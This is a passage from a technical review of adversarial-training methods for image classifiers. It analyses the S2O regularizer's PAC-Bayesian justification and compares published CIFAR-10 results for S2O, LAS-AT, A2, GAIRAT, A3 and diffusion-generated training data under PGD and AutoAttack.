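
The argument for the penalty starts from a generalization bound, which limits a classifier's error on new images in terms of its error on training images. Jin and colleagues used the PAC-Bayesian framework, which compares a prior distribution over weights, fixed before training, with a posterior distribution centred on the trained weights. The further the posterior moves from the prior, the more the bound allows test error to exceed training error.

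Earlier bounds of this type assumed that the posterior's noise was independent for every weight. Jin and colleagues allowed it to be correlated within each layer. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of m training images, their bound for a network with n layers is

$$\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}_0\;\le\;\widehat{\mathcal L}^{\text{adv}}_\gamma+\mathcal O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(nm/p)}{\gamma^2m}}\right)$$

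$$\Phi=\prod_l\|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}\;\Big(\sum_l\big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\big)\Big)^2$$

The left side is the robust error on new images. The first term on the right is the robust error on the training images, where an image also counts as wrong if the correct class leads by a margin of γ or less. B is the largest Euclidean length of an input, ε is the perturbation budget, and c depends on the network's depth and width. W_l is the weight matrix of layer l.

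R_l is the matrix of correlations among the random deviations of that layer's weights. R_l^c and R_l^r are smaller matrices that describe how the deviations correlate across the layer's columns and rows. The subscript 2 marks the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The determinant and the spectral norms enter the proof at different points. One part of the distance between posterior and prior grows as the determinant of R_l shrinks. The determinant is 1 when the deviations are uncorrelated and near 0 when some of them are almost determined by the others. A second part is the squared size of the weights divided by the variance of the noise. The noise must be small enough that, at least half the time, it changes no margin by more than γ/2. Correlated deviations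 add up and change the outputs more, so the proof needs a smaller variance, which makes the second part larger.

### Two correlated weights, worked by hand

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, so that it has only two weights. For this layer, R^c equals R, and R^r is just the number 2. With a correlation of 0.5,

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared Frobenius norm is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, the determinant is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the spectral norm is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 improves both quantities in the bound:

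| Correlation | Squared Frobenius norm | Determinant | −ln(determinant) | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.1 |

The determinant's contribution almost disappears. The correlation factor in Φ falls 13%, from (√1.5 + √2)² = 6.96 to (√1.1 + √2)² = 6.07. S2O can use the Frobenius norm as a substitute because it also falls, although it does not appear in this factor.

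### What the bound does not establish

The bound does not show that reducing the correlations makes a classifier more robust. It applies to the trained classifier without any noise, and it holds for whatever noise distribution the proof assumes. Jin and colleagues noted that a different choice of prior or posterior affects only how tight the bound is. The proof can therefore assume independent noise for any trained network, which gives a determinant of 1 and the smallest possible spectral norms. This always gives the lowest bound of this form and makes the correlations irrelevant. The noise does not have to be realistic, although Jin and colleagues considered independence unrealistic for real networks.

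The bound also covers a different attack from the one used in most of the experiments. It applies to perturbations of limited Euclidean length (an ℓ2 budget), whereas most of the tests limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255 (an ℓ∞ budget). Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. A bound with ε = 1.74 would cover every perturbation allowed by that ℓ∞ budget, but its training error would have to be measured against all perturbations up to that length, including ones that change a few pixels drastically. The Euclidean budget in Jin and colleagues' own tests is only 128/255, or about 0.5.

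Finally, the theorem assumes a fully connected network with layers of equal width, but the experiments use residual networks and transformers. The bound is better read as a reason to try the penalty than as a guarantee for the classifiers S2O produces.

### From the correlation matrix to a penalty on features

The determinants and spectral norms take far too much computation to evaluate at every training step, so Jin and colleagues simplified them in several stages. Each stage weakens the connection to the bound.

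1. They penalized the squared Frobenius norm of R_l in place of the determinant and the spectral norms. They proved that all of these improve together when every pair of weights has the same correlation, and found the same tendency in simulations of 10,000 random matrices with 9 or 16 rows. In general, the Frobenius norm does not determine the others.
2. They estimated the deviations with a Laplace approximation, which treats the loss around the trained weights as a quadratic bowl. The covariance of the deviations is then the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This assumes that the weights already sit at the bottom of the bowl, which is not the case while training is still under way.
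3. They split the Hessian into two factors. For one image, it is exactly the Kronecker product of a matrix of products between the layer's inputs and a matrix of the loss's curvature at the layer's outputs. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other.) Averaged over images, the split is exact only under further conditions, such as independence between the two factors. Without it, a layer of 1,000 units would need a matrix with 10¹² entries, or several terabytes of memory.
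4. They kept the factor for the layer's inputs and dropped the curvature factor. The squared Frobenius norm of a Kronecker product is the product of the two squared norms, so lowering one factor lowers the whole only if the other does not rise.
5. They applied the penalty only at the last layer, to save time. The bound adds up contributions from all layers.

A correlation matrix of three weights illustrates the loss in the first step. If every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the determinant is 0.648 and the spectral norm is 1.8. If every pair has a correlation of −0.4, the determinant is 0.392 and the spectral norm is 1.4. The squared Frobenius norm is 3.96 in both cases, although the first matrix has the better (larger) determinant and the second has the better (smaller) spectral norm.

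The penalty that remains depends on the activations a that enter the last layer, which serve as the network's final features for an image. With M as the average of aaᵀ over a batch, S2O inverts M, rescales it so that its diagonal entries are 1, and adds the squared Frobenius norm of the result to the loss:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{(M^{-1})_{ij}}{\sqrt{(M^{-1})_{ii}\,(M^{-1})_{jj}}},\qquad J=J_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\big(\|A_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2+\|A_{\text{perturbed}}\|_F^2\big)$$

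J_adv is the loss of the base method, such as PGD-AT or TRADES. Here α is the penalty weight, not PGD's step size. S2O computes the penalty once for the clean images and once for their perturbed copies.

Suppose two features take the values (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) on four images. The diagonal entries of M are 2.5 and the off-diagonal entries are 2.25. After inversion and rescaling, the off-diagonal entries are −0.9, so the squared norm is 1 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 3.62. If the values are (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) instead, the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the squared norm is 2, its minimum. The features in the first case are uncorrelated in the usual statistical sense, since each takes both values equally often whatever the other's value. Their squared norm is still above the minimum because M is computed without subtracting the averages. For two features, the penalty favours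 features that are active on different images.

The penalty has no direct effect on the last layer's weights, because they do not affect that layer's inputs. It changes the earlier layers, which produce the features. In practice, S2O is therefore a penalty on correlated features, although Jin and colleagues derived it from a theory about correlated weights. One of their illustrations is consistent with this. It maps the final features of Fashion-MNIST images (pictures of clothing) under PGD-20 in two dimensions, and the classes lie further apart with S2O than with PGD-AT alone.

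The published code simplifies the penalty further. According to the 2022 paper's appendix, it uses a fast approximation that penalizes pairs of highly correlated activations, and the paper leaves the details to the code. The method also has hand-set values besides α. Jin and colleagues tell users to change two constants in the code from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.98 and 0.02 when training with TRADES and AWP on CIFAR-100.

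### Does the penalty reduce the correlations?

Jin and colleagues estimated the correlations of some of the weights in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with S2O and one without. They used the Laplace approximation and, as a check, a sampling method that does not rely on it. For the latter, they added noise to a finished network, trained it for 50 more epochs at a very low learning rate, and collected 50 sets of weights whose loss stayed within 0.05 of the original. By both methods, the network trained with S2O had lower spectral norms and a higher determinant.

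The penalty thus seems to affect the quantities in the bound despite the approximations. However, the sampling check covers few weights, because a determinant computed from 50 samples is always zero for a group of more than 50 weights. The comparison also cannot show that lower correlations caused the gain in robustness, since the penalty also changes the features.

### Accuracy when S2O is added to PGD-AT

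The main experiments train a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs with and without the penalty. The PGD-20 attack uses the same type of budget as training.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 82.41 → 83.65 | 52.77 → 55.11 | 309 → 368 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 58.02 → 58.45 | 28.02 → 30.58 | 307 → 371 |
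| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.17 → 93.39 | 60.91 → 64.83 | 509 → 595 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 88.83 → 89.57 | 68.83 → 69.42 | 292 → 364 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 64.21 → 65.32 | 42.20 → 44.07 | 290 → 366 |
| SVHN | Euclidean length 128/255 | 94.02 → 94.93 | 66.76 → 76.19 | 477 → 586 |

S2O raises clean and robust accuracy in all six comparisons. For CIFAR-10 with the usual 8/255 budget, Jin and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points, from 47.1% to 48.3%, which is about half the gain under PGD-20. The gain of more than nine points on SVHN with a Euclidean budget is much larger than the others, and they report no AutoAttack score that could confirm it. On CIFAR-10, S2O adds only 0.59 points with a Euclidean budget, the kind that the bound covers, compared with 2.34 points with the 8/255 budget.

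The baseline is sound, since its 52.77% accuracy under PGD-20 almost equals the 52.79% that Wu and colleagues reported for the best checkpoint of PGD-AT on the same architecture. The gain from S2O is therefore in addition to the gain from early stopping.

Extra training time does not explain the gain either. S2O adds 59 seconds to a 309-second epoch, which is enough time for about two more PGD steps. Gowal and colleagues gained only half a point from adding six. When Jin and colleagues computed the penalty only on perturbed images, the epoch fell to 340 seconds. PGD-20 accuracy hardly changed, at 55.02%, but clean accuracy fell to 82.89%, so most of the gain in clean accuracy depends on computing the penalty on clean images too.

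AWP achieves a similar result on this network with less computation. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.60 points and training time by about 8%, compared with 2.34 points and 19% for S2O.

### A heavier penalty helps against PGD but not AutoAttack

Jin and colleagues varied the penalty weight α on CIFAR-10 and recorded PGD-20 accuracy on training and test images. Setting α to zero gives plain PGD-AT.

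| α | Clean (%) | PGD-20, training images (%) | PGD-20, test images (%) | Difference (points) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

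At α = 0.3, PGD-20 accuracy is 1.47 points higher than without the penalty, but AutoAttack accuracy is 0.6 points lower. Someone who tested only with PGD would conclude that S2O helps at this setting, but part of the apparent gain must be resistance specific to PGD. The 0.6-point drop is small enough to be chance. However, AutoAttack accuracy declines fairly steadily from α = 0.05 to 0.3, while PGD-20 accuracy stays above its value at 0.05, so the results under the two attacks do seem to diverge.

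The bound limits the difference between training and test accuracy, which shrinks from 9.56 points to 5.12 as α rises to 0.3. This agrees with the theory, but a smaller difference is not always an improvement, because it can come from a worse fit to the training images. At α = 0.1, higher test accuracy accounts for 2.34 points of the 3.17-point reduction. At α = 0.3, it accounts for only 1.47 of the 4.44 points, and a worse fit accounts for the other 2.97. At α = 0.4, almost the whole reduction comes from the worse fit.

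The best α also depends on the attack. PGD-20 accuracy on test images peaks at α = 0.1, and AutoAttack accuracy peaks at 0.05. Jin and colleagues used 0.1 for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 by default everywhere else, although S2O lowers AutoAttack accuracy for PGD-AT at 0.3. The other base methods may tolerate a heavier penalty, but Jin and colleagues report no similar test for them.

### The BPDA test

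The 2026 paper adds an attack called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for defences that block gradients. Some of these defences pass the image through an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. BPDA runs the real operation to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth substitute to compute the gradient.

| Dataset | Method | Clean (%) | BPDA, 20 steps (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
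|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.41 | 75.62 | 52.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT with S2O | 83.65 | 78.87 | 55.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 58.02 | 51.37 | 28.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT with S2O | 58.45 | 54.01 | 30.58 |

The BPDA test adds little because BPDA is a much weaker attack than PGD-20 here. It lowers the CIFAR-10 baseline's accuracy by about 7 points, compared with about 30 for PGD-20. S2O changes only the training loss, so the finished classifier contains no gradient-blocking operation for BPDA to replace. With exact gradients and the same settings, a 20-step BPDA attack would be the same as PGD-20. The much higher accuracy under BPDA means that its substitute gave worse gradients or that other settings weakened the attack.

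Jin and colleagues also tested attacks transferred from other adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, S2O raised accuracy under transferred PGD-20 from 62.63% to 63.87%. These attacks are also weaker than direct PGD.

### S2O with TRADES, AWP and MART

All the TRADES experiments below use α = 0.3. The wide residual network is a WRN-34-10.

| Dataset and classifier | Base method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
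|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.89 → 84.15 | 53.81 → 55.20 | 51.83 → 52.47 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | TRADES with AWP | 82.30 → 83.79 | 56.18 → 57.29 | 53.12 → 53.84 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES | 83.98 → 85.67 | 56.82 → 58.34 | 54.54 → 55.36 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES with AWP | 84.99 → 86.01 | 59.67 → 61.12 | 57.41 → 57.93 | 56.2 → 55.9 |
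| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | TRADES | 60.38 → 63.40 | 32.11 → 33.06 | 28.93 → 29.57 | 26.9 → 27.6 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | TRADES with AWP | 60.27 → 64.17 | 34.04 → 35.95 | 30.64 → 31.26 | 28.5 → 29.9 |

S2O raises clean accuracy by one to four points in every row, always more than the gain under AutoAttack. AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.7 to 1.4 points in five rows, so S2O does not simply trade robustness for clean accuracy. The exception is TRADES with AWP on the wide network, the most robust CIFAR-10 baseline in the table, where PGD-20 accuracy rises by 1.45 points but AutoAttack accuracy falls by 0.3. That fall is too small to show harm, but it shows that the PGD-20 gain overstates the benefit.

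In the table, adding AWP to TRADES raises AutoAttack accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 network by 3.1 points, and adding S2O raises it by 0.9. On the wide network, the gains are 3.5 and 1.4 points. AWP therefore improves robustness more, although S2O does more for clean accuracy. Using both gives the best AutoAttack accuracy on the small network and on CIFAR-100, so the two complement each other in most cases.

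The pattern reversed with MART on the wide network, where AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.1% but PGD-20 accuracy only from 58.31% to 59.29%. MART alone scored unusually high under PGD for its true robustness, and adding S2O narrowed the gap between its PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy from 7.1 points to 5.2. S2O did not help AVMixup, which trains on mixtures of clean and perturbed images with softened labels. Its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 39.7% to 39.3%, although its PGD-20 accuracy rose by 0.68 points. With PGD-AT as the base method, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points on VGG-16 and by 0.8 on MobileNetV2, another convolutional network.

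### Vision transformers, generated images and AR-AT

The 2026 paper extends the tests to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Jin and colleagues started from two models already trained on ImageNet and gave them 40 epochs of adversarial training. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes.

| Dataset | Model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
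|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B | 85.53 → 85.66 | 48.33 → 48.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT-S | 84.13 → 84.42 | 47.26 → 48.36 |
| Imagenette | ViT-B | 91.40 → 91.40 | 64.20 → 66.40 |
| Imagenette | DeiT-S | 90.40 → 91.00 | 60.20 → 63.60 |

The Imagenette gains of 2.2 and 3.4 points look the largest but may come from few images. All eight Imagenette figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so the gains would correspond to 11 and 17 images. The CIFAR-10 gains of 0.64 and 1.10 points are similar to those on residual networks.

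Jin and colleagues also took published WRN-28-10 classifiers, whose training had included a million images generated by a diffusion model, and trained them for five more epochs with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 88.61% to 88.93% and AutoAttack accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 31.0% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.3% to 31.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Jin and colleagues do not report a run with five extra epochs and no penalty, so the additional training alone might have produced these small gains.

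Excluding results with MART and on Imagenette, S2O raises AutoAttack accuracy most when combined with AR-AT, a method that penalizes differences between a classifier's responses to clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.77% to 53.16%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.89% to 90.45%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 24.18% to 27.09%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.15 points. This gain in robustness with a small loss of clean accuracy is the reverse of S2O's main effect with TRADES.

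The AR-AT figures probably come from *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, because the PGD-AT row in the same table has the 46.26% AutoAttack accuracy reported in that paper. If they do, the difference in the AR-AT comparison may partly reflect how each group trained its models and chose its checkpoints.

S2O also slightly improved a method for resisting attacks under three types of budget at once. The share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under all three attacks rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with smaller budgets, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with larger ones.

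### Repeat runs and an outside test

In the 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues wrote that they ran the main comparisons three times and left out the standard deviations because all were below 0.40 points. These comparisons include the PGD-AT, TRADES, AWP and MART results, but not the tests of different penalty weights. The 2026 paper does not mention repeat runs and gives no measure of spread for its new results on transformers, generated images, AR-AT and combined budgets.

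If the standard deviation is close to 0.40, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of almost 0.6. In that case, the 1.2-point AutoAttack gain over PGD-AT is fairly likely to be real, but the 0.4-point gain with generated images could easily be due to chance. The published figures may also not be averages, since the code's instructions describe the same figures as the best performance between epochs 100 and 110, or between 100 and 200 for some methods. The 2026 paper repeats the 2022 results for PGD-AT, TRADES and AWP to the last digit, so it does not independently replicate them.

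An outside group tested S2O as a base for its own method, LORE, which penalizes certain differences among a classifier's output probabilities (*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, 2024). Without either penalty, the group's WRN-34-10 trained with PGD-AT had 84.47% clean accuracy and 43.68% accuracy under PGD-20. With S2O, the figures were 85.57% and 47.84%, according to the paper's supplement.

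The gain of 4.16 points under PGD-20 is larger than any that Jin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but the outside group's baseline is weak. It classified 99.90% of the clean training images correctly, which is a sign of heavy overfitting. Wu and colleagues' PGD-AT reached 56.10% under PGD-20 on the same architecture, eight points more than the outside group's classifier reached even with S2O. The result supports the claim that S2O reduces overfitting, but it provides little evidence of how much S2O would improve a well-tuned baseline.

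The same group's ResNet-18 results allow a second comparison, in which both classifiers also use LORE. With PGD-AT as the base method, S2O raised PGD-20 accuracy from 45.30% to 47.24%. With TRADES, S2O raised it from 50.43% to 52.26%, and with MART only from 52.15% to 52.37%. Clean accuracy rose in all three cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. These gains are close to those Jin and colleagues reported for PGD-AT and TRADES. However, the outside group tested its S2O classifiers only with PGD, which made S2O's benefit look larger than it was in most of Jin and colleagues' experiments.

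## Clean and robust accuracy compared across the methods

The learned attackers and S2O all have reported gains over a baseline, but the baselines differ too much to rank the methods by their final scores. The change from each paper's own baseline is a better starting point, although a weak baseline can inflate it.

### Changes from each paper's own baseline

The table gives changes in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, with a test-time perturbation budget of 8/255 or very close to it. Training time is relative to the baseline, so 1.40 means 40% longer. Where a paper has no AutoAttack score, the table gives the result for another attack and names it.

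| Method | Base method | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT | PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | +1.06 | +1.89 | 1.40 (ResNet-18) |
| LAS-AT | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | −0.48 | +0.75 | not given |
| LAS-AT | AWP | WRN-34-10 | +2.17 | +1.62 | not given |
| A2 | PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | −2.76 | +1.32 | not given |
| A2 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | +0.89 | +1.95 | not given |
| A2 | MART | WRN-34-10 | +0.36 | +1.28 | not given |
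| A2 | AWP | WRN-34-10 | +1.97 | +0.82 | 1.05 |
| FGSM-SDI | PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | +1.23 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| S2O | PGD-AT | PreActResNet-18 | +1.24 | +1.2 | 1.19 |
| S2O | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | +1.69 | +1.4 | not given |
| S2O | TRADES with AWP | WRN-34-10 | +1.02 | −0.3 | not given |
| L2L, two steps | PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | −1.95 | none; PGD-20 +7.28 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent optimizer | PGD-AT | wide residual network | −0.36 | none; PGD-100 +0.85 | 2.2 (VGG-16) |
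| Recurrent optimizer | TRADES | wide residual network | −1.68 | none; PGD-100 +3.00 | 2.3 (VGG-16) |
| ADT, explicit | PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | +0.08 | none; PGD-100 +0.81 | nearly 5 |
| ADT, generator of perturbations | PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | +0.97 | none; PGD-100 +0.23 | just over 0.5 |
| Robustness-via-Synthesis | PGD-AT | WRN-28-10 | +6.92 | none; 100-step C&W −19.00 | not given |

Clean and AutoAttack accuracy both rise above the baseline in the method's own paper in seven of the eleven rows that have an AutoAttack score. These are LAS-AT with PGD-AT and with AWP, A2 with everything except PGD-AT, and S2O with PGD-AT and with TRADES alone.

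In two rows, robust accuracy rises but clean accuracy falls. A2 with PGD-AT loses 2.1 points of clean accuracy for each point it gains under AutoAttack, only slightly better than the 2.8 in the ReBAT paper's test, which just raised the training budget from 8 to 10. LAS-AT with TRADES loses 0.64 points per point gained, but its changes in clean and robust accuracy are both small enough that chance could account for much of them.

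FGSM-SDI raises clean accuracy and cuts training time by 72%, but it lowers robust accuracy by half a point. S2O with TRADES and AWP also raises clean accuracy, and its 0.3-point drop in robust accuracy could be noise.

The methods without AutoAttack scores are harder to compare. L2L and the recurrent optimizer lose clean accuracy, while both versions of ADT gain a little clean accuracy and a little robust accuracy under PGD. Robustness-via-Synthesis gains almost seven points of clean accuracy but loses 19 points of robust accuracy under C&W, so its results mostly move back towards those of a standard classifier.

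### Two versions of AWP and a six-point range for PGD-AT

On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, Jia and colleagues report 53.90% accuracy under AutoAttack for AWP and 55.52% for their own method, LAS-AWP. Jin and colleagues report 56.2% for one of their baselines, TRADES with AWP, which uses no learned attacker. Taken at face value, these figures put that baseline ahead of LAS-AWP.

The two baselines are different versions of AWP. Wu and colleagues reported 85.57% clean accuracy and 54.04% under AutoAttack for PGD-AT with AWP, and 85.36% and 56.17% for TRADES with AWP. The AWP row in the LAS-AT paper has the same clean accuracy as the PGD-AT version and an AutoAttack score within 0.14 points of it. Jin's baseline matches the TRADES version. The two-point difference between the baselines' AutoAttack scores therefore comes from the loss that AWP was combined with and is not evidence against LAS-AT.

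*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the public leaderboard, lists only one of the two versions of AWP on this network. Its figures for AWP, 85.36% clean accuracy and 56.17% under AutoAttack, are those of TRADES with AWP. LAS-AWP is 0.65 points less robust than that entry and 2.38 points more accurate on clean images, but the two methods differ in both the attacker and the training loss. A run of LAS-AT on top of TRADES with AWP, on the same network, would separate the two effects.

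LAS-AT does not appear in a copy of the leaderboard whose newest CIFAR-10 entries date from February 2022, possibly because the LAS-AT paper, from the same year, came too late. Jia and colleagues compared their method with the strongest entry that used no additional images, a WRN-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues. On the same architecture, LAS-AWP reached 85.66% clean accuracy and 57.61% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 85.29% and 57.20% for the Gowal model. The two models were trained in different setups, so a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence for the learned strategy. Despite its larger size, the LAS-AWP WRN-70-16 has two points less clean accuracy than LAS-AWP on WRN-34-10, possibly because the larger run used the TRADES version of AWP.

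The reported results differ more for FAT, one of the hand-made schedules in the LAS-AT comparison. Jia and colleagues list it at 87.97% clean accuracy and 47.48% under AutoAttack, while Croce and colleagues list 84.52% and 53.51% on the same architecture. The difference in clean accuracy again suggests that the figures come from two versions of the method. Under AutoAttack, LAS-AT with PGD-AT beats FAT by six points using the first set of figures and by 0.07 points using the second.

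Even plain PGD-AT has no agreed score. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran it as the baseline for A3, a small module that rescales a classifier's internal activations. Their results join those of five other groups, all on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10:

| Where the baseline appears | PGD-AT, clean (%) | PGD-AT, AutoAttack (%) | TRADES, clean (%) | TRADES, AutoAttack (%) |
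|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (AWP) | 86.07 | 52.60 | 84.65 | 53.08 |
| Jia and colleagues (LAS-AT) | 85.17 | 51.69 | 85.72 | 53.40 |
| Jin and colleagues (S2O) | not given | not given | 83.98 | 52.7 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues (A3) | 87.57 | 48.18 | 86.39 | 49.33 |
| Xu and colleagues (A2) | 87.30 | 47.04 | 84.65 | 53.08 |
| *Rethinking Invariance Regularization* | 86.06 | 46.26 | not given | not given |

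The PGD-AT scores span 6.3 points, more than three times the largest AutoAttack gain in the table of changes. Differences in learning-rate schedule and in how each group chose its checkpoint probably explain much of this range. Two of the three weakest baselines also have the highest clean accuracy, a pattern that robust overfitting often produces.

LAS-AT's reported gains over PGD-AT are smaller when the baseline is stronger. LAS-AT beats Jia's PGD-AT by 1.06 points in clean accuracy and 1.89 points under AutoAttack, but the same classifier beats Wu's plain PGD-AT by only 0.16 and 0.98 points. About half of the robust gain therefore disappears with Wu's baseline, although Wu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each attack, which slightly inflates their scores.

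A3 raises the AutoAttack accuracy of Gonçalves's baseline by 3.44 points, more than LAS-AT adds to Jia's. But its final accuracy is 51.62%, two points below LAS-AT's and also below that of Wu's PGD-AT with nothing added. Neither the gain nor the final accuracy separates the effect of the method from the way each group trained its classifiers.

### GAIRAT and gains that only PGD can see

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) gives more weight in the loss to training images that lie near the classifier's decision boundary. The idea is that these images are the easiest to attack, so the classifier should learn most from them. Jia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10:

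| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.17 | 55.08 | 53.91 | 51.69 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30 | 59.54 | 45.57 | 40.30 |

GAIRAT's robust accuracy is 4.5 points higher than PGD-AT's under PGD-20 but 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack. GAIRAT loses more than 19 points between the two attacks, and changing the loss that PGD maximizes from cross-entropy to C&W is enough to cause 14 points of that drop. The weighting evidently made the classifier more resistant to attacks on cross-entropy but not to other attacks on the same images.

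Wang and Liu report a similar result for GAIRAT, 41.80% under AutoAttack on the same architecture, and 43.30% for MAIL, another method that weights images by their closeness to the boundary. Croce and colleagues list a GAIRAT model at 59.64%, but it uses a WRN-28-10 network and has a clean accuracy of 89.36%. A neighbouring entry on that architecture, trained with extra unlabelled images, has nearly identical scores of 89.69% clean and 59.53% under AutoAttack. The GAIRAT model was very likely trained with such images too, and they would account for most of its robustness.

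For A3, Gonçalves and colleagues isolated the effect of rescaling activations by switching their module off in a trained classifier, which left the weights unchanged. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, turning the module on raised PGD-20 accuracy by 7.1 points, from 51.56% to 58.66%, but raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.56 points, from 46.72% to 47.28%. Almost all of the module's test-time gain therefore disappears under the stronger attack. Training with the module helps more, because even with it off, the classifier's AutoAttack accuracy is 2.4 points higher than the PGD-AT baseline's.

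The same study tested older modules that modify a classifier's activations, including CAS and CIFS, which try to suppress channels that carry misleading features. On the same network, CAS raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.9 points and CIFS by 2.2. But CAS lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points and CIFS by 0.6, so a gain under PGD can accompany a loss of robustness.

These cases matter most for L2L, the recurrent optimizer and ADT, which have no AutoAttack scores. Their classifiers trained against unusual attackers, and a classifier can learn to resist mainly the attacker it trained against. L2L's 7.3-point lead under PGD-20 is much smaller than the drop GAIRAT suffered, and ADT's gains of less than a point are smaller than those of CIFS. None of this shows that the three methods fail under AutoAttack. GAIRAT changes the loss weights and A3 changes the architecture, so neither closely resembles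 a method with a learned attacker. But PGD scores alone are not enough to distinguish a real gain from one like GAIRAT's.

### Generated images and larger networks

Two other methods have improved robustness much more while still using ordinary gradient attacks. One adds training images generated by a diffusion model, which learns from real pictures how to turn random noise into new ones. The other uses a larger network.

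Generated training images are different from the perturbations that ADT or L2L generates. A perturbation generator changes each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by at most 8 levels per pixel value, and the image keeps its label. A diffusion model produces new images of cats or trucks, which need their own labels, and PGD attacks them during training just as it attacks the real ones. The perturbation generator changes the inner maximization and the diffusion model enlarges the data set, so a researcher can use both.

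The leaderboard entries below are all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two come from *Initial Query*, where Carlini reproduced the top of the leaderboard as it stood around 2024. The rest come from the 2022 copy.

| Additional training images | Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-20 | 85.64 | 56.82 |
| None | WRN-70-16 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 100 million generated | PreActResNet-18 | 87.35 | 58.50 |
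| 100 million generated | WRN-28-10 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 50 million generated | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |

On WRN-70-16, the model trained with 100 million generated images has 9.0 points higher robust accuracy and 3.5 points higher clean accuracy than the one trained without them. The largest AutoAttack gain from any learned attacker in the table of changes is 1.95 points. Even the 18-layer network trained with generated images has higher robust accuracy than LAS-AWP on WRN-70-16 (58.50% versus 57.61%).

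The likely reason is that the additional images address the main weakness of PGD-AT, which fits its training images far better than new ones. A stronger or more varied attack gives the classifier new versions of the same 50,000 images, whereas a diffusion model can supply 2,000 times as many different images.

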